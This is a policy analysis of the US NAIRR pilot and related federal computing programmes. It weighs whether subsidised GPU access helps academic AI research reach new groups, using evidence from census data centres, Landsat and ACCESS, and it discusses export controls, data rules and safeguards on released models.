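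Small training runs are useful even though they don't produce a leading model. When OpenAI released CLIP, a model that connects images with text, researchers credited its success largely to how it compared matching and non-matching pairs during training. About three years later, controlled experiments showed that this method deserved less credit. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that academics are well placed to run such experiments, and that the field would learn faster if more groups could afford them.

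Allen and Taufer report that industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models Epoch AI identified for 2024, and academia produced none. These figures suggest that the NAIRR pilot didn't create an academic rival to the large developers in its first year, though one year was hardly enough time. Universities may still have built useful models that Epoch AI didn't count as notable.

Switzerland shows what a much larger public allocation can help produce. A respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey mentioned an initiative that would offer Swiss universities 10,000 H100s, over seven times the number of comparable chips in the five newer NAIRR systems. Apertus, the Swiss model described earlier, has 70 billion weights, but its developers had to assemble data and engineers as well as chips.

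### Whether computing or people hold research back

If the main shortage is of skilled people, more chips won't help much. AI researchers seemed to think this was the main shortage in a survey reported in CSET's *The Main Resource is the Human*. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) says the survey received 410 complete responses in 2022, two-thirds of them from academics.

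The survey asked people about the project in the last five years that had contributed most to their field. Ninety per cent said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to it, and 52% said the same of large amounts of computing. Asked what they would do first if their budget doubled, 52% chose to hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and only about a fifth chose computing. Respondents also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of computing.

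Still, 76% of them had at least sometimes changed a project over the previous two years because they didn't have enough computing. The heaviest users, especially academics, were the most worried about the future. CSET warned that offering large amounts of computing to everyone could widen the gap between heavy and light users, because heavy users would be the most eager to apply.

Academics and industry researchers reported similar numbers of GPU hours for their most demanding projects. This is compatible with the evidence of a divide between them, because the academics may have had slower GPUs and most people who work on AI in industry don't train frontier models.

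The survey is a poor guide to building a large model today because it closed months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Hao and colleagues found that the share of accepted papers on large general-purpose models rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024, so many more researchers now work in a field where computing matters a lot.

People also choose projects that fit their resources. One respondent to the CSET survey was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked". A professor who gave up on large models years ago could truthfully say that a lack of computing rarely stops her, although she might have chosen different work with more computing. Gelles and colleagues mention self-selection as a possible explanation for the difference between heavy and light users.

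Even so, the survey gives good reason to doubt that chips alone would turn a university into a frontier developer. Khandelwal and colleagues also see a gap in expertise with large training runs, and people learn to manage thousands of chips mainly by doing it. NAIRR's training and user support may therefore matter as much as its GPUs for groups that want to train larger models. When CSET asked what the government should provide, 325 respondents chose grants and 268 chose computing. They could choose both, but a grant can also pay for an engineer.

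### What smaller allocations can do

Most academic research on large models starts from a model that someone else has trained. In Hao and colleagues' sample, 13% of papers were about initial training, 36% were about adapting a trained model, and 49% were about running one. Gil and Jha reported that many academic projects need small or medium amounts of computing, and that researchers often fine-tune smaller models on individual computers.

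An allocation too small to train a large model can still change what one does. Suppose a group wants an open-weight model with 70 billion weights to get better at finding software flaws. It gives the model 10,000 problems with 64 attempts at each, and trains it to repeat what worked. This is a form of post-training, the further training that developers do after the main run. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, there are 6.4 billion tokens in total. With the usual 2 FLOP per weight to generate each token and 6 to train on it, the total is

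8 × (70 × 10⁹) × (6.4 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

At the speed assumed for the Ohio project, this takes about 2,500 H100 hours. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train, so the job might take two or three times as long, but it would still cost under $25,000 at $3 an hour. It uses less than a thousandth of the compute needed to train a 70-billion-weight model from scratch, as in the background section's example. A company might spend far more on post-training, and one pass like this might not match its results.

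Memory is a bigger obstacle than processing power for the group. In a common training setup, the software stores about 16 bytes for each weight, including the weight itself, the correction to it and running averages of past corrections. For 70 billion weights that is 1,120 gigabytes, the full memory of 14 H100s. A laboratory with four GPUs couldn't train the model this way, though it could freeze the original weights and train a small number of extra ones. With 16 linked H100s from NAIRR, it could probably train the whole model. The subsidy may therefore matter most for groups that need between 16 and a few hundred GPUs, which is more than most laboratories own but far fewer than a frontier developer uses.

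Specialised scientific models vary widely in how much compute they need. Training AlphaFold took roughly 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 could do in about 70 hours, so four H100s could do some 500 such runs in a year. A research group would still need the right data and people who understand the biology. The largest biological models since then have taken far more compute than AlphaFold, and more than most single NAIRR allocations would provide.

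Researchers can also do influential work with modest hardware. Chen and colleagues ranked papers from 2020 to 2023 by the power of the GPUs they reported. In each year, the top fifth had 84% to 90% of the total GPU power but received only 27% to 32% of the citations. After allowing for differences in topic, year and venue, a tenfold increase in GPU power was associated with a rise of only about 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. GPU power measures the size of the machine, not how long it ran, and citations don't measure how capable a model is. But the results suggest that a researcher with a small allocation has a reasonable chance of doing work that others use.

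### The Energy Department's new machines

The only Energy Department hardware in the NAIRR catalogue of January 2026 was Argonne's test machines. Dahan and colleagues listed the department's supercomputer centres separately, among other places where researchers could apply for time. A NAIRR award therefore doesn't automatically give access to the department's largest computers.

Some of those computers will be far larger than anything in NAIRR. In October 2025 the department announced two new machines for Argonne, to be built with Nvidia and Oracle. Equinox was to have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Solstice 100,000. If each chip is about as fast as a B200 and runs at 40% of full speed, Equinox could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. At that rate, it would need about 21 months to train a model with as much computing as Grok 4, and Solstice would need about two months.

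A team would need the whole machine for that, and the department normally divides its largest computers among many projects. INCITE, its main competition for outside researchers, awards up to 60% of the time on its leading supercomputers. If Equinox followed the same rule and 80 teams shared that time equally, each would get about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year, more than the whole 2024 NAIRR allocation would have delivered at the same 40% rate. That is only 0.4% of the computing used to train Grok 4, but it is enough to train a model with 40 billion weights on almost 9 trillion tokens. Dozens of outside teams could build fairly large models if they had the data and staff.

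It is unclear whether outsiders will get a share close to that. Companies are partners in the new machines and may want some of the computing time, and the department's own laboratories and the Genesis Mission will need some too. The rules for existing supercomputers may not apply to the new ones.

Companies have pledged the Genesis Mission resources on the scale of a frontier training run. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million, and Nvidia alone has pledged $1 billion. But if the companies' $2.4 billion in pledges were split equally among the 297 projects, each would get about $8 million. Even if all of that went to computing, at $3 per H100 hour it would buy less than 1% of the compute used to train Grok 4. The government could probably support a much larger run by giving most of these resources to one team, but it would have to turn away hundreds of scientific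 projects.

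## Does subsidised access reach researchers who lacked it?

NAIRR could increase the number of people who study and adapt advanced AI, though it can't turn a university into a frontier developer. The size of any increase depends on who gets the computing time. An allocation may allow a team without GPUs to start work, but it makes a team that already has plenty only somewhat faster. Nobody seems to have measured how often NAIRR does each. The best evidence on subsidised access comes from two government data programmes, one used mostly by economists and the other by environmental scientists.

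### What happened when research data centres opened

Economists who wanted to analyse confidential census records once had to travel to the Census Bureau's headquarters near Washington. Thirty-one research data centres opened around the country between 1994 and 2019, and *Benefits of Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* puts the current number at 33. In *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023) used the openings to measure how access affected economists' work.

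Comparing people who use the data with people who don't would be misleading, because talented or well-funded economists are more likely to apply. Nagaraj and Tranchero instead followed 10,060 economists who do mainly empirical work, from 1990 to 2019. They compared those whose university gained a centre with similar economists elsewhere, using this model:

papers in a year = β × Open + researcher effect + (university tier × year) effect + error

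Open is 0 until an economist has a centre at her university and 1 from then on. The researcher effect removes lasting differences between people, and the tier-and-year effect removes trends shared by universities of similar research strength. β is the effect of the centre after these adjustments.

The method fails if centres opened where research was about to improve anyway. Interviews with administrators suggest this wasn't the usual pattern. An opening often depended on a change of university leadership or one professor's campaign, and could come years after the grant. NSF also wanted centres spread across the country, so Stanford had to wait until 2010 because Berkeley already had one. Economists' output showed no unusual rise before a centre opened.

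The effects were large in percentage terms:

- Economists published 116% to 118% more papers that used the confidential data. The starting level was tiny, so this is about one extra paper a year for every 170 economists.
- They published about 18% more papers in leading journals, or roughly one more a year for a department with 40 empirical economists.
- Their output weighted by citations rose by 25% to 35%, and policy documents cited their work more often.

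Use of the data took three to five years to level off after an opening. The NAIRR pilot is not yet three years old, so even a good evaluation today might miss much of its effect.

Economists who never published with the data gained too. When Nagaraj and Tranchero excluded everyone who had published with it, the effects shrank by only 21% to 25%. They think economists near a centre learned about new questions and methods from colleagues. In support of this, they found no gain for theorists or in departments where few people used the data. They also found gains only among economists who cited research from the centres, but this is weaker evidence, since productive economists probably cite more research of every kind.

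It is less clear that the centres helped the researchers with the fewest resources. Less research-intensive universities gained centres at about the same pace as prestigious ones. But use of the data fell by more than half over the first 50 miles from a centre, and beyond about five miles the users were mainly economists with outside grants. A funded economist can pay a research assistant to get security clearance and work in the locked room. An economist whose university isn't a partner in a centre usually also has to pay $15,000 to $20,000 a year.

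Established researchers write a disproportionate share of the papers that use confidential census data. Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026), in *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*, compared 589 of these papers with about 91,000 that didn't use the data. Of the census papers, 59% had an author who had already published in one of the top five economics journals, compared with 38% of the others. The gap was smaller for departmental prestige, with 42% of the census papers and 35% of the others having an author from a top-ten department. One administrator told them that an hour's commute is enough to stop a researcher from applying.

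### Cheaper satellite images

NASA's Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth since 1972. In 1985 the US government handed the programme to a private company, which sold images for $4,400 each and banned customers from sharing them. The government took the programme back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free.

In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (2020), Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan studied about 24,000 publications that used or mentioned Landsat. They divided the Earth into blocks about 115 miles across. By 1985, clouds and technical faults had left some blocks with far fewer good images than others, so cheaper access should have helped research on the well-photographed blocks more. After 1995, the number of publications about those blocks roughly tripled relative to the others, and the number of highly cited ones rose about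 sixfold.

The growth came mostly from universities ranked 50th to 200th in the world and from poorer countries. Papers by newcomers introduced 3,982 places that nobody had studied with Landsat before, compared with 1,965 for papers with an experienced Landsat author. This is partly because newcomers wrote more papers, but each of their papers was also 15% more likely to introduce a new place. One Chinese team used the images to study a freshwater snail that spreads disease in Sichuan, a subject that Western scientists might have ignored. This supports the argument that who has the resources influences which questions get studied.

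The evidence on who entered is weaker than the evidence on the number of papers. The figures on new places are descriptive, so they don't isolate the policy's effect. Science was growing quickly in China and other countries in the 1990s, and some newcomers would probably have appeared anyway. A university ranked 150th in the world is also hardly poor.

A typical study needed about six images, so the cost of its images fell from $26,400 to $15,000, which was still too much for many small groups. Landsat data became free only in 2008, according to *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*. The right to share images may therefore have mattered more to newcomers than the lower price.

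### What carries over to computing

Many scientists can use the same satellite image at once, but only one team can use a given GPU hour. Landsat could therefore add newcomers without taking anything from experienced users. NAIRR has to choose between the two groups whenever demand exceeds supply, so a larger share for small colleges leaves less for others unless the total grows. If a funded team publishes a model and its code, though, people who never applied to NAIRR can build on them.

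Computing is also easier to get elsewhere than confidential data. An economist can't buy the census records of individual firms anywhere, but an AI researcher whose NAIRR application is rejected may be able to use her campus cluster, rent chips or borrow time from a colleague. Some allocations will replace computing that researchers would have found anyway. This is presumably more common at rich universities, so the same GPU hours should make more difference when they go to researchers with no alternative.

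NAIRR's users work remotely, so they don't face the commute that puts economists off. But they still need staff who can get a program to run on an unfamiliar supercomputer, just as distant economists needed an assistant who could sit in the locked room. NAIRR probably has spillovers too, since a student who learns to fine-tune a model on one of its machines can show the rest of her department.

The two data programmes also suggest that vetting discourages newcomers. Landsat required no background check and attracted many new users, while the census system requires months of checks and serves mainly established ones. Other differences, such as the fields involved and the need to travel, could explain part of this. But the contrast supports requiring little or no review for low-risk projects.

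### Who uses the national supercomputers

NSF has subsidised computing for academics for decades, mainly through the XSEDE programme and, since September 2022, its successor ACCESS. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These figures appear to come from *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024), which analysed the machines' usage records for the same ten years.

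| Type of institution | Share of users | Share of computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universities with very high research activity (known as R1) | 70.8% | 77.3% |
| Universities with high research activity (R2) | 8.3% | 5.8% |
| Larger master's universities | 5.3% | 1.0% |

ACCESS says it has served 2,082 research institutions. The roughly 146 R1 universities equal 7% of that number, so a small minority of institutions used most of the computing.

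Use is even more concentrated among individuals. In the first 16 months of ACCESS, about 10% of users used 90% of the computing. The top 10% of project leaders accounted for slightly less than 80%.

These shares don't prove that the programme favours the well-off. R1 universities do most academic research that needs a supercomputer, and if they employed 71% of the people who do such work, their share of users would be proportional. R1 status is also a poor measure of the computing resources a researcher has. Allen and Taufer found that the median R1 university in states that qualify for EPSCoR, a federal programme for places that have historically won little research funding, spent $6.1 million on computing research in fiscal 2024, compared with $14.9 million for R1s in other states. A professor at one of the poorer R1s may have no GPUs of her own, yet she appears in the same row of the table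 as a professor at Stanford.

The table also misses many light users. It covers jobs on the large shared machines but leaves out cloud computing. It also counts all users of each science gateway, a website that runs standard analyses for one field, as one user. Gateways reported 35,185 people running jobs in those 16 months, three times as many as used the machines directly, though some may be counted more than once because gateways don't share their user lists. Gateway users consumed only 3% of the computing. So small amounts of computing probably reach a much broader group than the table suggests, but large amounts do not.

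The trend is mixed. Between 2011 and 2017 the number of institutions using the national machines rose by about 80% and the number of users by 93%, according to *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018). But White and colleagues found that the number of active project leaders stayed flat from 2014 to 2023. The number of users grew because groups got larger, mostly as more graduate students ran jobs. This trains more people, but in the kind of research groups that already had access.

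ACCESS says it has doubled the number of projects and project leaders compared with XSEDE. This doesn't necessarily contradict White and colleagues' count, which ends in December 2023 and includes only leaders whose projects had run jobs. ACCESS made small requests much easier, and many of the new leaders may have small allocations. Large requests still go to a review board twice a year, and the larger award types account for most use of the big machines.

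### Grants, staff and deadlines

Free computing doesn't pay for students, engineers or the time to write an application. Allen and Taufer argue that the gap in these resources is growing. They cite a survey of 57 computing departments that grant doctorates, in which research spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile in the latest year but barely changed at the 10th and 25th. In fiscal 2025, NSF's total funding across all fields held steady, but the number of new grants fell by about 20% and the success rate dropped from 26% to 19%.

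The Genesis Mission may add to this advantage. Applicants to its $293 million call had only about six weeks for the first phase. A university with proposal staff, lawyers and an existing company partner could manage that, but a professor at a teaching college who had to find partners first would have struggled. Thousands of proposals still arrived, but nobody seems to have published a count of the teams that gave up. Allen and Taufer present the problem as a risk for researchers to investigate, which seems right given the evidence.

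NAIRR's short request form takes far less work than a federal grant proposal. But reviewers consider a team's readiness and experience, which could favour established groups. They also consider the team's need for the resources, which should favour teams without them. How reviewers weigh these criteria probably affects who gets access more than the length of the form does.

Less is known about the colleges most likely to lack computing. The spending survey covers only departments that grant doctorates, and most of the economists in the data-centre study worked at doctoral universities. *Application of the cyberinfrastructure production function model to R1 institutions* estimates the value of investing in campus computing, but by design it covers only R1 institutions.

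### Why NAIRR's published counts don't answer the question

NSF reports NAIRR's reach mainly as totals. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students across all 50 states, Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico. The number of projects has since passed 800. NSF doesn't appear to have published how much computing went to each institution or type of institution.

Total counts of projects, states and GPU hours don't show how evenly a programme distributes access. Suppose a programme has 800 projects in 50 states, and gives 720 of them 500 GPU hours each and the other 80 20,000 hours each. The 80 large projects receive 1.6 million of the 1.96 million hours, or 82%, which is close to the pattern among project leaders on ACCESS. A second programme could have the same totals but give every project 2,450 hours.

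The state count is especially weak evidence, because one project per state is enough to reach 50 and nearly every state has a large research university. Even a full breakdown by institution would not show what each team could have used without NAIRR.

NSF's published examples give mixed evidence on whether NAIRR reaches researchers who lacked access. Bates's article on the early awards, *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, describes how Southern Oregon University, which has few computing resources of its own, used NAIRR to teach machine learning to undergraduates. The University of Southern Mississippi also used it for teaching. The research projects in the article are at places such as Michigan, Illinois, Utah and the laboratory of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. If these examples were typical, NAIRR would be widening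 access for education more than for research. But Bates chose only a handful from over 150 awards, and the robotics researcher at Middle Tennessee State University mentioned earlier doesn't fit the pattern.

NSF's evaluation plan for fiscal 2026 wouldn't settle the matter either. NSF planned to study either the pilot's lessons or its early results in one priority topic, such as human health, using interviews, document review and descriptive analysis. This could help improve the programme, but the plan mentions no comparison with similar researchers who had no allocation, and no NAIRR evaluation with such a comparison seems to be public.

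NSF could quite easily publish a breakdown of GPU hours by type of institution. It already lets anyone filter its grant data by institution, type of institution and EPSCoR status. Congress has also told it to analyse changes in grants to minority-serving and emerging research institutions up to the end of 2026, according to the statute on govinfo. NSF could analyse GPU hours in the same way.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off

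A better study would compare teams that narrowly won a NAIRR allocation with teams that narrowly lost, a method economists call regression discontinuity. If reviewers score proposals and the programme funds those above a certain mark, applicants just above and just below it should be similar, so any later difference between them is probably due to the award.

The first measure is each team's total computing from all sources over the following year. Suppose the average award is 5,000 GPU hours, and teams just above the award cutoff used 6,000 hours in total while those just below it got 2,500 elsewhere. The award added 3,500 hours, and the other 1,500 replaced computing the winners would have obtained anyway.

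The researchers could then estimate what the added computing achieved:

effect per GPU hour = (Y₁ − Y₀) ÷ (H₁ − H₀)

Here Y₁ and Y₀ are the average results, such as papers published or models released, just above and just below the mark, and H₁ and H₀ are the average hours used. If the winners published 1.4 papers each and the losers 1.05, the effect would be 0.35 ÷ 3,500, or one extra paper per 10,000 hours. This assumes the award helps only through computing. NAIRR also offers training and user support, so some of their effect would be counted as the effect of GPU time.

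To find out whether NAIRR adds new actors, the study would group applicants by the computing they already had. NAIRR could collect this information by asking every applicant what computing the team can already use. If teams with four GPUs or fewer gained much more computing and did work they couldn't do otherwise, the programme would be adding new actors. If most of the added results came from teams with large clusters, it would mainly be strengthening established groups.

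Comparing teams just above and below the award cutoff would be difficult in practice. NAIRR may not use a single score, and its matching committee can change the size of an award. Only winners have to report on their projects, so NSF would need to survey the unsuccessful applicants. With 100 teams on each side of the cutoff and about half of them publishing a paper, even a simple comparison of publication rates would reliably detect only a difference of at least around 20 percentage points. The actual study would need more teams because it also has to allow for how results change with the score. ACCESS has more applicants, but only its largest requests go to the review board, and those come mainly from experienced users.

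NAIRR could also hold a lottery among proposals that reviewers consider equally good when there isn't enough computing for all of them. This would make the comparison cleaner, and it might be fairer than asking reviewers to rank those proposals.

Neither method covers people who never apply, who may have the least access. To study them, NSF could copy the design of the data-centre study. If NSF's regional AI hubs open at different times, researchers could compare colleges near the early hubs with similar colleges whose hubs have not yet opened. Before the first hub opens, they would need to start recording what access both groups of colleges have.

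## Can access be confined to approved people and uses?

A subsidy can help people the government meant to exclude, even if the award goes to the right team. Team members move on, a computing job may not match the approved proposal, and people can copy a trained model or a dataset. The case for conditional access depends on safeguards that work at each of these points. Supporters of chip controls want to know whether a subsidy at home undoes part of what the controls achieve abroad.

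### People

NAIRR checks identity mainly through universities, using institutional email addresses and team lists. These checks show who a researcher is but not who else she works for, which agencies mostly depend on her to report. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), for example, generally verifies such disclosures beyond its required pre-award checks only if it receives an allegation, according to *Research Security*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. NIH also doesn't ask about every past affiliation.

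Many foreign nationals can legitimately use NAIRR, and the Energy Department's national laboratories employed or hosted nearly 2,000 Chinese nationals in 2025, according to *Containment Breach*, by the House Select Committee on China.

The deemed-export rule limits what such people may see. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States legally counts as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. US permanent residents and refugees are exempt. Suppose the Ohio researcher starts a project on fever-detecting thermal cameras, and a manufacturer sends her confidential details of how it makes a controlled sensor. Her university would probably need a licence before letting a doctoral student from China read them, even if the file never left Ohio.

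The rule covers technology and source code but not the use of a machine, so the same student can normally run jobs on an American supercomputer without a licence. A seller would need a licence to ship that computer's chips to China.

The project's results may also be free of export controls under the exemption for fundamental research. The exemption applies to research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as long as the team hasn't accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or security reasons. If the researcher and her student invent a better way to train models on blurred images and intend to publish it, the student can discuss the method with anyone, in any country. The method would not qualify if the manufacturer had reserved the right to block publication. The sensor details stay under control in both cases, because the exemption for results doesn't extend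 to controlled technology used in the research.

Most NAIRR projects qualify for the exemption because their results have to be publishable. The exceptions are likely to be commercial. In its first call, the NAIRR Pilot told researchers who expected to produce commercially valuable intellectual property to deal directly with the computing providers. A team that keeps its results secret under such an arrangement could lose the exemption.

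The policy behind the exemption dates from 1985, when the Reagan administration decided that the government should restrict federally funded fundamental research only by classifying it. The House committee thinks this leaves too much research unrestricted. It cites an analysis that found more than 160 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and later returned to China, where they supported research that included hypersonic weapons. The number doesn't show how much any of them took from Los Alamos. But a licence can control only which files a student reads, and she keeps skills such as managing a large training run after her access ends. Teaching people such skills is one of NAIRR's main purposes.

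### Uses

A computing centre can check part of what a researcher promised. Its scheduling software records which account ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. Other tools measure memory use and how hard the chips worked. The Ohio researcher asked for 700 hours to do 20 runs on a single H100. If her account started a job on 64 chips, staff could easily notice, and the job would use up her allocation in about 11 hours.

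Staff can tell much less from the records about what a model is learning. Under the 6 × N × D rule, the compute needed depends on the number of tokens, not their subject. Training her model on a billion tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP whether the text is doctors' notes or material about toxins, and the two jobs would take about the same time and memory. Staff could open the files to check, but they would then be reading patients' medical records.

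*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) includes among its unsolved problems how to ensure that public computing is used for its stated purpose. Providers already collect a lot of general data about customers and their jobs. It is an open question whether software could use these data to distinguish training a model from running one or from work that doesn't involve AI, or to recognise a cyberattack. The software would have to keep up with new chips and programs, protect users' privacy, and work even when users disguise what they are doing.

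Even a good classifier would produce mostly false alarms, because misuse is presumably rare. Suppose a centre runs 10,000 jobs a month and five of them are misuse. A classifier that catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate jobs would flag four or five cases of misuse and about 100 legitimate jobs. Staff could review 105 jobs a month, but they couldn't fairly suspend anyone because of a flag alone, since more than 95% of flags would be wrong.

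A more ambitious approach is to have the hardware confirm what it ran. Some chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can sign a statement about the program and data it processed. NAIRR could approve a program in advance and later check the signature, without seeing the data. Reuel and colleagues caution that existing hardware lacks the firmware to do this for AI jobs, and that the checks could slow large jobs too much. They also discuss having a developer save snapshots during training, so that a trusted outside cluster could verify that the reported process produced the model. Randomness in training makes this hard, and so does finding a cluster everyone trusts.

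Both methods would suit a large, fixed training run better than ordinary research, in which people rewrite their programs every day. They also prove only that the approved program ran, so somebody still has to judge whether the program was a good idea. The same tools could also let a government monitor people who are using chips for harmless purposes.

Model credits are easier to supervise because the company that runs the model can screen each request. BIS's rule for foreign data centres avoids the problem of supervising use, since it depends on who the customer is and how much computing the customer gets, regardless of what the computing is used for.

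For everything else, programmes rely on follow-up. NAIRR asks teams to write their own progress reports. The House committee alleged that the Energy Department didn't monitor its research grants at all after awarding them, even where it had set security conditions. The department's research-security office now assesses risks before and after an award and can refuse funding, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*. It isn't clear how often the office finds a problem after an award.

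### Models

A trained model is easy to move. The Ohio researcher's model has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a memory stick. NAIRR expects her to release what she makes as far as possible, and once she posts the weights, anyone in Shenzhen can legally download them.

No published NAIRR rule seems to require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. The Genesis Mission doesn't appear to have such a rule either, though its executive order requires vetting of the people who get access. The Census Bureau reviews everything that leaves its research data centres, but it checks for facts about individuals and firms.

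Most academic models probably don't need a safety review. A programme could review only projects that use a lot of computing or add hazardous data to a strong open-weight model. Reviewers would then want to know how much the project had changed what the model can do. Suppose the original model correctly answers 30% of a set of hazardous biology questions. If the adapted version also scores 30%, releasing it adds little risk, because the original is already public. If it scores 70%, the project has added hazardous knowledge, and the reviewers should ask who needs the weights.

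Reuel and colleagues point out that such a test gives only a lower limit on the harm a model could do. They also list building models that resist harmful modification as an unsolved problem, so a team can't count on safeguards inside the weights to survive release.

The federal control on model weights, which BIS repealed in November 2026, wouldn't have filled this gap. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. NAIRR's five newer systems, running together at 40% of full speed, would need almost six years to do that much computing. BIS had also chosen not to enforce the control, so the repeal changed very little for universities.

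The end of the old export control on model weights could matter more for the Energy Department's planned machines. Solstice, with 100,000 chips, could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks if one team used the whole machine. Under the old control, a company that trained a closed model on Solstice would have needed a licence to send the weights to many countries. The government would now have to rely on the terms of its agreement with the company, or on an emergency order like the one it sent Anthropic in June.

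### Data

NIH restricts models trained on people's genetic records more tightly than NAIRR does. Researchers who want individual-level genomic data from NIH's controlled-access repositories must apply and sign an agreement not to share the data. In March 2025, NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* applied the same terms to generative AI models. Approved researchers may train a model if NIH agrees to that use, but they may share it only with approved collaborators and must give it up when the project closes, unless NIH renews the project. They also can't enter the data into a public chatbot.

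NIH adopted this rule because a model can reveal records it was trained on. The rule would also keep a dangerous capability from spreading, though that isn't its purpose. The drawbacks are that outside scientists can't check the model and that a useful one may be lost when its project ends.

NIH presented the restriction as lasting until it issues further guidance. NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) asked in May for ways to prevent leaks while still encouraging innovation. In December the agency proposed a single policy for all its controlled-access data and took comments until 18 March 2026. AMIA (2026), an association for medical informatics, asked NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled settings, which would let other approved scientists repeat the work without anyone releasing the model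 weights.

NIH also restricts access by country. Its *Implementation Update* (2025) barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access repositories from 4 April 2025. Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* reported that, according to an NIH spokesperson, the agency was also ending existing projects in those countries. The repositories cover subjects such as cancer, Alzheimer's disease and adolescent brain development, and scientists in China had made heavy use of one cancer database.

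NIH linked this ban to a Justice Department rule on bulk sensitive data, which took effect the same month. The rule prohibits or restricts deals that would give those six countries, or people and companies tied to them, access to large amounts of Americans' personal data. Human genome data counts as "bulk" if it covers more than 100 people, and health records do if they cover more than 10,000. A hospital therefore couldn't sell the genomes of 150 patients to a company in Beijing.

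The Justice Department's rule generally exempts work done under a federal grant, so agencies have to set their own limits for the research they fund. In September 2025, NIH went further than the rule by restricting the sharing of human tissue and other biological samples. Its policy covers samples that researchers obtain with new or continuing NIH funding, according to Morrison Foerster's *NIH Adopts Bulk Sensitive Data Policy Beyond DOJ Rule Requirements* (2025).

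These rules don't all exclude the same people. One might exclude a Chinese citizen doing a doctorate in Ohio, and another an American who works at a state university in Beijing.

| Rule | What it depends on | The student in Ohio | The American in Beijing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deemed exports | Citizenship or permanent residence | Her university needs a licence to show her some technology | Not a deemed export, but sending him the technology is an ordinary export to China |
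| NIH's ban of April 2025 | Location | Can get access through her university | Barred |
| Justice Department rule | Location, ownership and employer | Generally unaffected while she lives in the United States | The rule covers his university |
| Senate version of the CREATE AI Act | Place of work and ties to four governments | Eligible unless she works or acts for the Chinese state | Excluded |

A programme that used only one of these tests would miss people whom another would identify. Using all of them would exclude many students with no tie to a foreign government.

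Federal data are also only part of the health data available. The Atlantic Council's *The US AI health data collision* notes that American companies, universities and other groups offer many health datasets, some to anyone on the internet, and that many companies can use personal health data for AI far more freely than a hospital can. NIH's limits give the most protection where its records are larger or more detailed than anything on the open market.

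### Proven cases and allegations

Good evidence shows that researchers have broken disclosure rules. According to GAO, NIH received 697 allegations of possible foreign interference between 2017 and 2025 and found disclosure violations in 264 cases (38%). NIH or the researcher's institution acted in 223 of those, for example by barring people from awards. But a disclosure violation is a failure to report a tie or a source of money, which doesn't by itself show that data or computing time reached anyone who shouldn't have had it.

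Auditors have also found safeguards weak enough that data could have leaked, though they did not find that any had. All of Us is an NIH programme that collects health and genetic information from volunteers nationwide. *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that NIH didn't make sure the organisation running the programme's data centre limited approved users' access as its own policies required. NIH also hadn't told the organisation about the national security concerns over genetic data, so the organisation couldn't consider them when choosing its protections. GAO reported in April 2025 that the health department didn't fully oversee the security of the genomic data it shares.

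The largest numbers come from Congress and are harder to interpret. The House committee counted about 4,350 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Energy Department support and involved Chinese institutions. About half involved what the committee calls China's defence research and industrial base. That category includes whole universities with defence ties, so a paper on batteries by a civilian department could count. A joint paper shows that people worked together, but not that the Chinese co-author used an American supercomputer or learned anything beyond what the paper reports. *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), from the House Select Committee on China, announced a similar count of more than 1,400 papers linked to Defense Department projects, and the same caution applies to it.

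The committee alleges that the Energy Department allowed people and institutions tied to China's defence research to use advanced computing through researchers the department funds. It says more cautiously that these resources "may be exploited" to help China. The committee also found department-funded papers whose authors had used Chinese national supercomputers. Because China provided the computing in those cases, the worry is instead about what the authors shared in return.

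The committee says that a federally funded research centre found serious security failures at the national laboratories, and that a department official then classified its report. If so, the public record probably understates the problem, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

No public report seems to document an excluded party using a NAIRR allocation. This is only weak reassurance, because the pilot is less than three years old, its allocations are small, and nobody is required to look for such cases. An excluded group would also have little reason to take the risk, since it can download most of what NAIRR projects produce.

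### What restriction costs universities

Universities reply that their existing safeguards work. According to the House committee, the Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities, argues that most researchers act in good faith, violations are rare, and too much regulation would stifle innovation and work with other countries. The committee calls the safeguards "largely performative" because they depend on researchers' own reports, which universities rarely verify. GAO's findings about NIH support the committee on verification, but they don't establish how common violations are. NIH is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, so 697 allegations in nine years is a small number, though an agency that rarely checks will miss some violations.

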